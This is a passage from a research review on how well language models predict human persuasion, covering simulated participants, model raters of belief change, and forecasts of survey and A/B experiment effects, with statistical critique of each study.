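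Anthropic offered three possible explanations: the models might favour arguments they had written themselves, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

The human scores may have been part of the problem too. Most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one point, and an average over three people is not very reliable. If differences between arguments accounted for 10% of the variation in individual changes, the average of three people's changes would have a reliability of 0.25, and even a perfect rater's scores would correlate only 0.5 with it. The poor correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the problem came from the models.

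Other studies have been more encouraging. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites work by Khan and colleagues in which models' judgements of persuasiveness were "fairly correlated" with people's. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model and a group of people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time.

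The comparison slightly favors the model, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. On average, 65% of the people sided with the majority, so the model's 72% is still higher on this fairer comparison.

But these people judged how persuasive an argument seemed. Someone can admire an argument without changing their mind, or change their mind because of a dull fact. Choosing between two arguments also only ranks them, and doesn't show how far either would move anyone.

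### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested whether a model newer than the four in the Shen study can predict, from a transcript, how many points a real person's belief shifted. The closest recent studies examine only whether someone's view changed.

Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Each pair had one reply that changed the poster's view and another reply to the same post that didn't. When role-playing the poster, the models picked the reply that changed the poster's view between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best and the much older GPT-4o-mini did worst, so models may be improving, but not by much.

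As outside observers, all eight models leaned towards predicting no change. Even an ideal rater would not score 100%, because a poster who changed their mind only after further discussion counts as unpersuaded by the first reply.

The models also tended to make similar errors. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the real posters, so averaging several models would not remove much of the error. In the role-playing test, replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade real posters but less likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the real posters and, on average, 24% of the models playing them. This last comparison is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies, or around 60, were purely emotional.

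Accuracy on the same forum is much higher when the model can read how the poster responded. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3.2 read real discussions and score, on a nine-point scale, how strongly the poster had been influenced. DeepSeek's area under the curve was 96%, meaning that a discussion in which the poster changed their view had a 96% chance of getting a higher score than one in which they didn't. Random guessing would give 50%.

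However, a poster who has changed their mind normally says so in a reply, because that is how the forum records changes of mind. Han and colleagues also removed the poster's final message and had a model write a replacement. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 66.9% when the model writing the replacement had a description of the poster, and to 60.5% when it didn't. Some of the drop may have come from replacements that misled DeepSeek. Even so, the 96% accuracy seems to come mostly from recognising changes of mind that people have announced.

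The participants in the Shen study were asking for advice, so they had less reason to say that they had changed their minds, or by how many points. But a rater that reads their replies still has more evidence than a forecaster that sees only the chatbot's messages. A rater's accuracy will therefore depend on both how capable the model is and how much people reveal as they talk.

Better data for testing newer raters now exist. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's initial views on a statement and asked them to rate their agreement after each of its messages. The researchers used newer models to simulate the people being persuaded, but not to predict the real people's ratings from the transcripts.

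Their human data suggest that predicting an individual's shift would be difficult. The researchers sorted 84 participants into two groups by the pattern of their ratings. One group of 44 barely moved, changing by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The other 40 moved by about 44 points on average, mostly early in the conversation, before drifting part of the way back. The sorting exaggerates this contrast because it depended largely on how far people had moved.

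## Do simulated people change their minds as much as real people?

In most studies that compared simulated people directly with real people, the simulated people changed their minds more often or by more. The main exceptions are simulations that started from a real person's first rating. Some of these came close to the average human shift, and a few fell short of it.

### Building a simulated target

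A model that simulates a target has to work out the second rating from a persona, a first rating and the persuasive message.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* describes an experiment with 391 people in Britain. Each person rated their agreement with a statement on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football or weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read three Reddit comments on the topic, rated the statement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. They repeated this for the other two topics. For each participant, the researchers wrote a persona based on the participant's demographic details, personality scores and familiarity with the topic. They gave a model the persona, the participant's first answer and the same three comments, and asked it for the second answer.

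Other researchers make different choices at each step. The persona can describe a real participant (a digital twin) or someone who doesn't exist. The first rating can come from the real person or from the model. If the persuasion happens in a conversation, the model also has to write the target's replies. The persuader responds to those replies, so an unrealistic one early on can make the rest of the conversation unrealistic too. Some researchers avoid this by giving the model the first part of a real conversation and asking only for the next message.

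The source of the first rating matters most, because if a real person starts at 90 and the simulated version starts at 50, only the simulated version can rise by 30 points.

### When people barely move

The largest direct comparison concerns attitudes to the environment. *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulated participants based on those people's data, and 1,200 invented personas. Each participant either read a fixed statement or talked to a standard or personalised chatbot. The messages appealed to moral values, the participant's future self or practical action, or used whatever approach the model chose.

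The real people barely changed their attitudes, while both kinds of simulated participants changed theirs significantly. The digital twins were closer to the real people than the invented personas were, but they still changed too much.

A statistically significant shift may still be small here. With 1,200 participants, a before-and-after change of 6% of a standard deviation is enough to be significant, and researchers can make almost any simulated shift significant by running more simulations. But the human sample was just as large, so sample size doesn't explain the difference between people and simulations.

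A bigger limitation is that a study in which people hardly change their minds can't show whether simulations underestimate persuasion, because there is almost none to underestimate. These results show that simulations can produce persuasion where there was little or none. They don't show what those simulations would do in the political experiments where AI shifted people's views by 9 to 13 points.

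*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, reports a similar contrast, but the study is easy to misread. The researchers gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated their topic for at least ten minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that took the opposite side, and for some of these the chatbot also had personal information about them. The control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The researchers measured how far the people and the chatbot moved in either direction on a five-point scale.

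| Group | People's average absolute change | GPT-4o's average absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and web search | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted. Compared with the control group, the standard chatbot added 0.12 points to people's average change, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's own position moved by 1.20 points, ten times that amount.

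The comparison is lopsided, however. People in the human control group also read a persuasive message and had ten minutes to think about it, and they changed their ratings by 0.75 points. GPT-4o's control figure is zero because the researchers had assigned its starting position and it had no conversation that could change it. In raw changes, GPT-4o moved 1.19 points and the people it debated moved 0.87, a ratio of about 1.4. The people's change equals about 22 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which is not small, although much of it may be noise. The margin of error on the chatbot's added effect also includes an extra 0.46 points.

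GPT-4o was also acting as the persuader rather than simulating a person, and the researchers measured how far it drifted from the view they had told it to defend. In 89 of the 166 conversations across the two chatbot groups, the gap between the two sides closed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 it closed mainly because the person moved. The result is still relevant to simulated targets, which also have to hold an assigned view. A model that gives up its position within ten minutes of argument is unlikely to play a stubborn person well.

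Three other studies also found that simulated people change their minds more than real people do. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 dialogues between agents with different personalities and found that the agents' belief shifts were larger than human baselines. The agents' political personas also varied less within each group than real people do. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models changed their answers more easily than people when they saw the opinions of others. In an experiment by Rieger and Roesler, cited in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates*, simulated participants moved their estimates towards advice far more readily than people did and rarely stuck with their first judgement.

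### Starting from the person's own answer

The results of the study of 391 people are more mixed. Because each simulation started from the real person's first answer, any error in its second answer is also an error in the predicted shift. The table shows the published errors converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where one step on the five-point scale equals 25 points.

| Model | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
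|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.5 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +1.5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.8 | 18 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.4 | 19 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.3 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.0 | 23 |

After correcting for testing six models, the researchers found a statistically significant mean error only for Llama. They found no systematic bias in the other five, a much better result than the environmental study would suggest.

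But errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Each participant read a set of comments that mostly supported the statement, mostly opposed it, or was balanced, so a model that overreacted equally to both sides could still have a mean error of zero. The researchers did find that differences by topic and by set of comments cancelled out in the overall average.

The absolute errors of 16 to 23 points are harder to judge. People most often kept their first answer, so a simulation that repeated it would be a hard baseline to beat.

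The models changed their answers more often than people did, but in smaller steps. They typically moved one place along the scale where a real person would either stay put or move further. Their average absolute shift was slightly larger than the human average, and the size of their shifts varied less. Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones. A simulated population would therefore include many people who shifted slightly and very few who changed their minds substantially.

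The models also could not predict which comments people found convincing. The correlation between a model's ranking of the three comments and the ranking by the person it was simulating was between −0.04 and 0.02, depending on the model. People disagreed about which comments were best, but each model tended to favour the same comments regardless of persona.

When the researchers withheld the real first answers and had the models generate them from the personas, all six models got the distribution of first answers wrong, and then got the second answers wrong too. Removing both demographics and personality from the personas changed the mean error only slightly, from −0.3 to +0.1 points for GPT-5 Mini and from −1.4 to −1.8 for Qwen. These characteristics hardly predicted belief change in the human data either, so they gave the models little useful information.

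This may explain why the digital twins in the environmental study did better than the invented personas. A twin can start with a real person's attitudes, but the model has to make up the starting attitudes of an invented persona. The same explanation suggests a problem for simulations of social media, in which agents influence one another over many rounds. Even if the agents begin with real people's opinions, each later round starts from opinions that a model produced. The researchers call this "simulation drift".

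Moore and colleagues also found that simulations do fairly well when they start from realistic beliefs. In one part of their study, 76 people reported their belief in a statement and in several related claims, before and after a conversation with GPT-5. The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated people who had similar starting beliefs. A plain language model's answers were off by an average of 14.5 points out of 100, compared with 15.1 for the answers of another real person with similar starting beliefs.

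Matching that benchmark is a modest result, because one randomly chosen person's answers are a poor predictor of another's. A simulation that always gave a typical answer would beat the benchmark while showing none of the variety of real people. The error also averages in the related claims, which the persuader wasn't directly arguing about, and the test used a single statement.

### Moved by repetition

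Even if a simulated person's opinion moves about as far as a real person's, it may move for the wrong reasons. Moore and colleagues tested this with a persuader that made no arguments and only repeated, in every turn, that the statement was true or that it was false. The plain simulated target moved 7.6 points further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, the simulated target initially gave a rating of 3 to the claim that governments should have the right to censor the internet. Its rating was still 3 after GPT-5's arguments but rose to 92 after repetition alone.

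The researchers then ranked six persuaders by how far they moved the plain target. The one that only repeated itself came second, ahead of four of the five leading models. It came last against a target built around an explicit network of beliefs. The researchers didn't test repetition alone on real people, but it is hard to believe that it would persuade them more than most leading models would.

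The direction of the argument also affected how far the simulated people moved. When GPT-5 argued for and against the same statements, with starting ratings that mirrored each other, the plain target's movement differed by an average of 15 points between the two directions. The difference was 24 points for a version with extra information about related beliefs in its instructions. On whether people convicted of serious crimes should regain the right to vote, that version went from 1 to 93 when GPT-5 argued in favour, and stayed at 99 when GPT-5 argued against. A simulation can therefore seem too easy or too hard to persuade depending on which side the researcher asks the persuader to take.

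### Customers who don't walk away

Ratings are only one sign of persuasion. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with people deciding whether to spend their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid.

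Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and had a model write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages for the customer's apparent interest, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

Among customers who never paid, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 22% of the real messages seemed to show someone considering a purchase, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" But the share of messages that showed a decision to buy was 4.3% for both.

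On the five-level scale, the simulated messages showed too much interest by 0.40 for customers who never paid and by 0.09 for those who did. Chen's main claim is that simulations fail specifically with customers who don't buy. Chen then told the model that the customer might be uninterested, impatient or evasive, to test whether better instructions would help. The messages for non-buyers now showed too much interest by only 0.10, but those for buyers showed too little, by 0.19. The difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed (0.30 before and 0.29 after), and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

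That conclusion is too pessimistic, because even an ideal simulation would show a difference of this kind. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations, but one is about to write "Busy" and leave, while the other is about to ask the price and will later pay. A model that sees only the conversation can do no better than write "Busy" half the time for each. On average, the simulated parent will then seem more interested than the parent who left and less interested than the parent who paid. The instructed simulation shows this pattern.

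A fairer test is the average error across all customers. Chen's sample had roughly equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, but about 72% of the service's customers in the data didn't pay. With that weighting, the original simulation still overestimated interest by about 0.31 on average, and adding a simple instruction reduced the overestimate to 0.02.

In the original simulation, customers also responded much too strongly to sales tactics. After the agent made a pitch, 45% of real customers' messages showed they were considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. Hindsight can't explain this contrast, because the contrast doesn't depend on who eventually paid. A company that used such simulations to choose its sales tactics would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

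### Too much pushback

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most simulated people argue more than real ones, the opposite of what the results above would suggest. The study used real conversations in which a user stated a position and a chatbot then either challenged or endorsed it. Models wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the chatbot had said or insisted on the user's position.

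| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The figures for real users and Luna come from 1,777 conversations. Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 of these, in which real users pushed back at nearly the same rates as in the full set.

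Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the chatbot disagreed with them, but disagreement did not change how often Luna pushed back. The other models responded to disagreement roughly as people did, but all except Haiku pushed back too often.

Luna was more sensitive than real users to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot challenged the user, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the challenge correct and 49% of the time if it didn't. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. Luna sometimes disputed the claim it was supposed to defend. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the edge. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

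Showing Luna examples of how real users had replied to similar challenges or endorsements lowered its overall rate of pushback to about 24%, but it still pushed back as often on endorsements as on challenges.

The study has some weaknesses. The conversations with challenges differed from those with endorsements in other ways, such as topic and length. The judge was the same model as one of the simulators, and it recognised only about 45% of the human disagreements in a separate set. The table also leaves out users who stopped replying. Real users did this more often after a challenge, while simulated users rarely did it.

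People leaving the conversation may explain why these results seem to conflict with Chen's. Real people often resist by losing interest, giving a curt answer or closing the window. A language model asked to write the next message tends to engage with what the other side has said, for example by asking the price or correcting a fact. This keeps the conversation going and gives the persuader another chance, which it might not have had with a real person.

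Someone can push back against a claim and still end up 10 points closer to the other side. But if simulated ratings follow the same pattern as Luna's replies, a simulated target will resist false claims much more than true ones. Its ratings would then move less than real people's towards false claims, such as the conspiracy theories that AI models successfully promoted to real people.

### Similar scores for people and simulations

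The best evidence that simulated people behave like real ones comes from *Ψ-Bench*, a benchmark by Han and colleagues that tests how well language models persuade simulated clients. The researchers had five people write descriptions of themselves and hold a total of 50 debates with a language model. They then built a simulated client from each description and had it debate the same model. DeepSeek V3.2 rated the persuasive effect of every conversation on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.94 with real people and 4.77 with simulated ones, and the scores for matching conversations had a correlation of 0.45.

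The effect score is DeepSeek's impression of how far the client was influenced, based on what the client wrote. The study doesn't describe anyone rating their own agreement before and after the debate. If these scores did measure attitude change, they would suggest that simulated people move about as far as real ones, or slightly less.

That impression has some value, but DeepSeek's high accuracy on Reddit discussions seemed to come mostly from recognising when posters had announced a change of mind. A slightly older version predicted the shifts in Shen and colleagues' advice conversations only roughly. Someone who politely writes "good point" but keeps their rating would probably get a higher score than someone who complains and changes their rating by 15 points.

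The sample is also small. The fifty conversations came from five people, ten each, so one unusually stubborn participant could shift the human average by more than the 0.17 points that separate the two groups. Simulated clients sound about as persuaded as real ones to a model reading the transcript, but the comparison can't show whether their attitudes change by the same amount.

### Where simulations overshoot, and where they fall short

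| Set-up | Simulations compared with people | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personas, environmental attitudes | Move too far | Doudkin and colleagues |
| Digital twins, environmental attitudes | Move too far, but closer | Doudkin and colleagues |
| Personality-based agents in dialogue | Move too far | Al Ali and colleagues |
| Real first answer, three comments | Average close for five of six models; move too often, in steps that are too small | *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates* |
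| First answer generated by the model | Wrong first and second answers for all six models | *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates* |
| Simulated customers | Too interested, especially after a sales pitch | Chen |
| Simulated customers told they may lose interest | Close on average | Chen |
| Simulated debate clients | Similar scores from a model judge | Han and colleagues |

Simulated people can also change their minds less than real people do, most clearly in the study of 391 people. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of universal basic income and half saw one against it. Reading the comments lowered real people's support by 0.43 points with the favourable wording and 0.36 with the unfavourable one, or about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points among Gemini's simulated participants, and by 0.50 and 0.13 among Claude's. Averaged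 over the two wordings, Gemini's simulated participants moved about 75% as far as the real people and Claude's about 80%, although both moved further than the real people with the favourable wording.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found both overestimates and underestimates across a wider range of psychological tasks, though overestimates were more common. One underestimate came from a task that doesn't involve persuasion, which compared people's own comfort with the comfort they expected their peers to feel. The typical gap was 1.71 points among people and 0.63 in the simulations.

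## Do models get the size of experimental effects right?

Models usually get the size of effects wrong, even when they rank the effects in nearly the right order. Across 70 American survey experiments, GPT-4's forecasts correlated closely with the real results but were about twice as large. In a test on website headlines, a smaller model predicted only about two-fifths of the real effect.

### Seventy survey experiments

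Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published the test of 70 experiments in *Nature* in 2026. Their archive contains 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Every experiment had a nationally representative sample and was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to report only the most impressive results. Such selective reporting would have inflated the human effects and made the model's overestimates look smaller than they were.

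The forecasts come from simulated participants:

1. The researchers describe a hypothetical American to GPT-4, choosing the descriptions so that together they represent the population.
2. They show GPT-4 the material from one condition of the experiment, followed by the survey question.
3. GPT-4 estimates how this person would answer.
4. The researchers repeat this with many descriptions and average the answers in each condition.
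5. They subtract the comparison group's average from the message group's average.

If the simulated answers average 58 with a message and 52 without it, the predicted effect is 6 points.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues that preceded the article, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. Its totals (476 effects and 105,165 participants) differ slightly from the article's, so the final correlation may not be exactly the same, but the article also describes it as strong.

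GPT-4's training data includes a great deal of social science, but memory of published results is unlikely to explain its accuracy. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. This was slightly higher than for studies the model could have seen, which may be because the two sets contain different experiments and some experiments are easier to forecast than others. The *Nature* article also found high correlations for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cutoff. It found high correlations for predictions from prominent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so the result is unlikely to be due to something peculiar to GPT-4.

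However, the predicted effects were too large. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the article, says they were about twice as large as the real ones.

A correlation of 0.85 may also be near the high end of what to expect. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison of 156 experiments in which the correlation was only about 0.5.

Models seem to have more trouble predicting differences between groups of people. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 by Cui and colleagues. GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. An interaction is a difference between effects, such as when a message moves young people further than old people. To predict one, a model has to predict two effects accurately and subtract one from the other, which cancels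 much of what it predicted correctly and leaves the errors.

Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is consistent with the poor results on interactions. If most messages have about the same effect on every group, a model can rank them correctly within each group and still fail to predict which group a particular message will move more. A campaign needs that second prediction to tailor its messages.

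### The cost of predicting double

Predictions that are twice too large can have a very high correlation with the truth and still be no more accurate than predicting that nothing works. Let r be the correlation and b the calibration slope, with both measured from zero rather than from the averages. Divide the squared error of the predictions by the squared error of predicting zero for every effect. The result is:

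relative squared error = (1 − r²) + r²(1/b − 1)²

The term 1 − r² is the error that remains after ideal rescaling, and the rest of the error comes from using the wrong scale. When b is 0.5, the error from the wrong scale equals r², so the total error is 1 whatever the correlation.

Suppose real effects are typically 4 points (as a root mean square), r is 0.85 and b is 0.5. The raw predictions are then typically off by 4 points, the same as if the model predicted no effect every time. Halving the predictions would reduce the typical error to 2.1 points.

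"Twice as large" could also mean that the typical predicted effect is twice the typical real effect. In that case b would be slightly lower, about 0.43, because some of the variation in the predictions is error. The raw error would be 5.1 points, which is worse than predicting zero, and the error after rescaling would again be 2.1 points.

These figures are calculated from the reported correlation and the approximate factor of two, so the errors in the archive itself may differ somewhat. Part of the remaining 2.1 points would also be noise in the experiments, which measure the real effects only to within a few points because they average about 1,700 participants each, divided among two or more conditions.

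GPT-4's predictions contained a good deal of information about which effects were larger, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would not have benefited from it. Rescaling the predictions works when the right multiplier is known, but the multiplier comes from human results.

### Many messages for one purpose

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in these studies than with the effects in the main archive.

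One likely reason is that the effects in a megastudy are more alike. The main archive has about seven effects per experiment, and the experiments cover different topics and questions, so much of the correlation could come from predicting which kinds of experiment produce larger effects. A megastudy has about 40 effects, many of them from messages with the same purpose, so a model has to distinguish good messages from slightly better ones.

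A narrower spread of true effects can lower the correlation even when the forecasts are no worse. Suppose each forecast equals the true effect plus an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Forecasts and effects will correlate 0.86 if the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, but only 0.55 if it is 2 points. Megastudies may be harder to forecast for other reasons, such as the kinds of outcome they measure.

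The megastudies are the more relevant test for anyone choosing a message. A health agency with 20 drafts of a vaccination message needs to know which draft is best, not whether vaccination messages have smaller effects than some other kind of message. The correlation of 0.85 for the main archive probably exaggerates how well GPT-4 could identify the best draft.

### Human forecasters

The correlations on the megastudies were lower, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In the main archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Lippert and colleagues had found a similar result in a single large experiment, where GPT-4 and the combined forecasts of 119 experts were almost equally accurate.

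Individual forecasters can be much worse than these comparisons suggest. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts by political professionals. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations predicted the effectiveness of 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues no better than members of the public did.

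It may seem strange that campaign professionals do so badly when a panel of experts can reach a correlation of 0.87. The tasks differed, and with about eight messages per issue, the practitioners faced the same difficulty as a forecaster of megastudies. But pooling also makes a large difference. If each person's forecasts correlate r₁ with the real effects, and any two people's forecasts correlate c with each other, the average of n people's forecasts has this correlation with the real effects:

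r₁ / √[c + (1 − c)/n]

If one person's forecasts correlate only 0.3 with the results (r₁) and any two people's forecasts correlate 0.15 with each other (c), the average of 10 people's forecasts correlates 0.62 with the results, and the average of 100 people's correlates 0.75. Averaging helps because each person knows a little and people mostly make different mistakes, which cancel out.

GPT-4's forecasts are also averages over many simulated people, but the same model simulates all of them. Averaging removes the randomness in its answers but not any consistent error about what persuades people. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, perhaps because people and models make partly different mistakes.

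Matching a panel of human forecasters is therefore a bigger achievement than matching the one consultant a campaign might otherwise have hired. Since the professionals in the Yale study did no better than the public, a model may well be the better choice for many organisations that can't assemble a panel. But none of these studies compared a model with practitioners on the same political messages.

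### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers can't check the predicted effect of a simulated experiment that nobody has run, so they usually check whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. Li and Ji tested this method on a climate change experiment in 62 countries and found it close to useless for judging predicted effects.

Li and Ji had three small models predict belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees participants would earn by doing a tedious task (from 0 to 8, which Li and Ji rescaled to 0 to 100). As in the earlier comparison, the models nearly matched regression on individual answers but had about twice its error on treatment effects.

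The regressions had the advantage of learning from real participants' answers, so the gap between them and the models is not very surprising. The measured effects are also noisy. Dividing 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the measured effect in a country by about 3 points on average. Noise could account for much of the regressions' error of a little over 4 points, but it can't explain the models' errors of around 9 points.

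Li and Ji chose two ways of improving the prompts. They tested candidates only on the comparison group, because a researcher forecasting a new experiment wouldn't know its effects. One method added the answers of six similar people from the same country. The other had the model reason in steps about the person's values, beliefs about the climate and sense of obligation, following a theory of why people act to protect the environment.

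| Method | Average error on individual answers | Average error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |
| Profile only | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Profile and similar people's answers | 22.8 to 25.0 points | Higher than with profile only in 8 of 9 cases |
| Profile and reasoning from the theory | Better in some cases, worse in others | 5.4 to 5.8 points |

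The similar people's answers gave all three models their lowest individual errors, so anyone choosing by realism would have picked them and ended up with less accurate predictions of the effects. For tree planting, the error in Gemini's predicted effects rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points and the error in Claude's from 8.4 to 44.2. An error of 44 points is about three and a half trees out of eight.

This happened even though the model was given some real answers from people in the same condition of the experiment, who had received the message. Nobody forecasting a new experiment would have those answers. Noise in the benchmark doesn't explain the result, because Li and Ji compared every prompt with the same human effects.

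Instructing small models to reason from the theory brought their error to within about a point and a half of the regressions' error, so they can do fairly well here with the right instructions. But it is hard to know which instructions are right. The theory was designed for environmental behaviour, so a researcher forecasting the effect of a message about immigration would have to find another approach and a way to check it.

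Across countries, Li and Ji also found only a weak correlation (0.10) between how realistic the models' answers were and how accurately they estimated treatment effects. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini's answers were most realistic, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where its estimated effects were most accurate. This evidence is less convincing than the prompt comparison, because noise in each country's measured effects would hide part of any real relationship. Still, they found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

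### Attitudes and actions

A model can give realistic answers and still produce the wrong effects if it assumes that people act on their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with tree planting. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was 0.39 when the model was given only their profiles and 0.75 when it reasoned from the theory. Li and Ji suggest that the models partly inferred what people would do from what they would say.

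This can't be the whole explanation, because the theory produced the most accurate effects overall even though its link between belief and action was the strongest and so the least realistic. When Li and Ji told the model not to assume such a link, its errors on tree planting grew for all three messages they tried.

They also rewrote the messages to see whether GPT-4o-mini's predictions depended on the argument. One message said how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. When Li and Ji reversed its argument, the model's overestimate of its effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 points for policy support. The predicted effect on tree planting hardly depended on the argument. Removing the persuasive force raised it by 3.5 points, and reversing the argument lowered it by 1.3.

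The model therefore seems somewhat able to predict how a message changes what people say they believe, but much less able to predict how it changes what they do. Real attitudes and actions can also change differently. In the petition experiments, the conditions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures, so even a forecast that gets the size of attitude change right is a poor guide to donations or votes.

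### Two-fifths of the effect

The clearest underestimate comes from *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), which used old experiments from the website Upworthy. In these experiments, known as A/B tests, Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted how many clicked. From the archive of 32,487 tests, run between 2013 and 2015, the researchers selected 417 in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't.

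The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each headline and asked what percentage of typical Upworthy readers on Facebook would click on it. They averaged ten answers per headline, then compared the average predicted difference between the two kinds of headline with the average difference in the real data.

Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points, or about 12 clicks per 10,000 views. GPT-4o-mini predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 4 to 5 clicks, which is only 39% of the real effect.

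The model probably hadn't memorized the results. When Persson and colleagues gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, its completions had little in common with the originals.

The 39% figure is rather uncertain because both effects are small and have sizeable margins of error. If the two errors are independent, the 95% range for the share is roughly 17% to 76%, which excludes both an accurate prediction (100%) and a doubled one (200%). But this is one effect of one headline feature, averaged over 417 tests, while the *Nature* study compared 469 separate effects. It shows that underestimates happen, but not how common they are.

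Persson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in the model's answers. Randomness does cause this kind of shrinkage when researchers use the answers to fit a correction, because it weakens the measured relationship between predicted and actual clicks. But it can't explain why the raw prediction was too small. If the model's answers for each headline vary at random around some average, the difference between the two groups' averages becomes less precise, but not smaller. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have estimated that question headlines would make little difference.

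Another possibility is that the model's predicted click rates were too low in general. If a model predicts half the actual click rates, it will also predict half the actual difference in clicks, even if it is right about the percentage by which a question reduces clicks. The instructions gave a click rate of 0.80% as an example answer, which may have influenced the level of the predictions.

Correcting the predictions with human data raised the recovered share to between 48% and 68%, depending on the method. With the more flexible methods, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Persson and colleagues say these methods closed the gap, but that is a stronger claim than the result supports, because the best estimate is still about a third too small.

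Unlike the *Nature* study, the headline study measured a behaviour instead of a survey answer, used a smaller model, and asked the model directly for a percentage of readers instead of simulating people one at a time. Any of these differences could have turned an overestimate into an underestimate.

### Choosing a message and planning a campaign

If predicted and actual effects both follow a bell curve, a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects will pick the stronger of two randomly chosen effects 82% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it will do so 67% of the time. Either is useful to someone who has too many drafts to test, even if the predicted effects are too large. Li and Ji therefore recommend using simulated effects to screen ideas before a study with real people.

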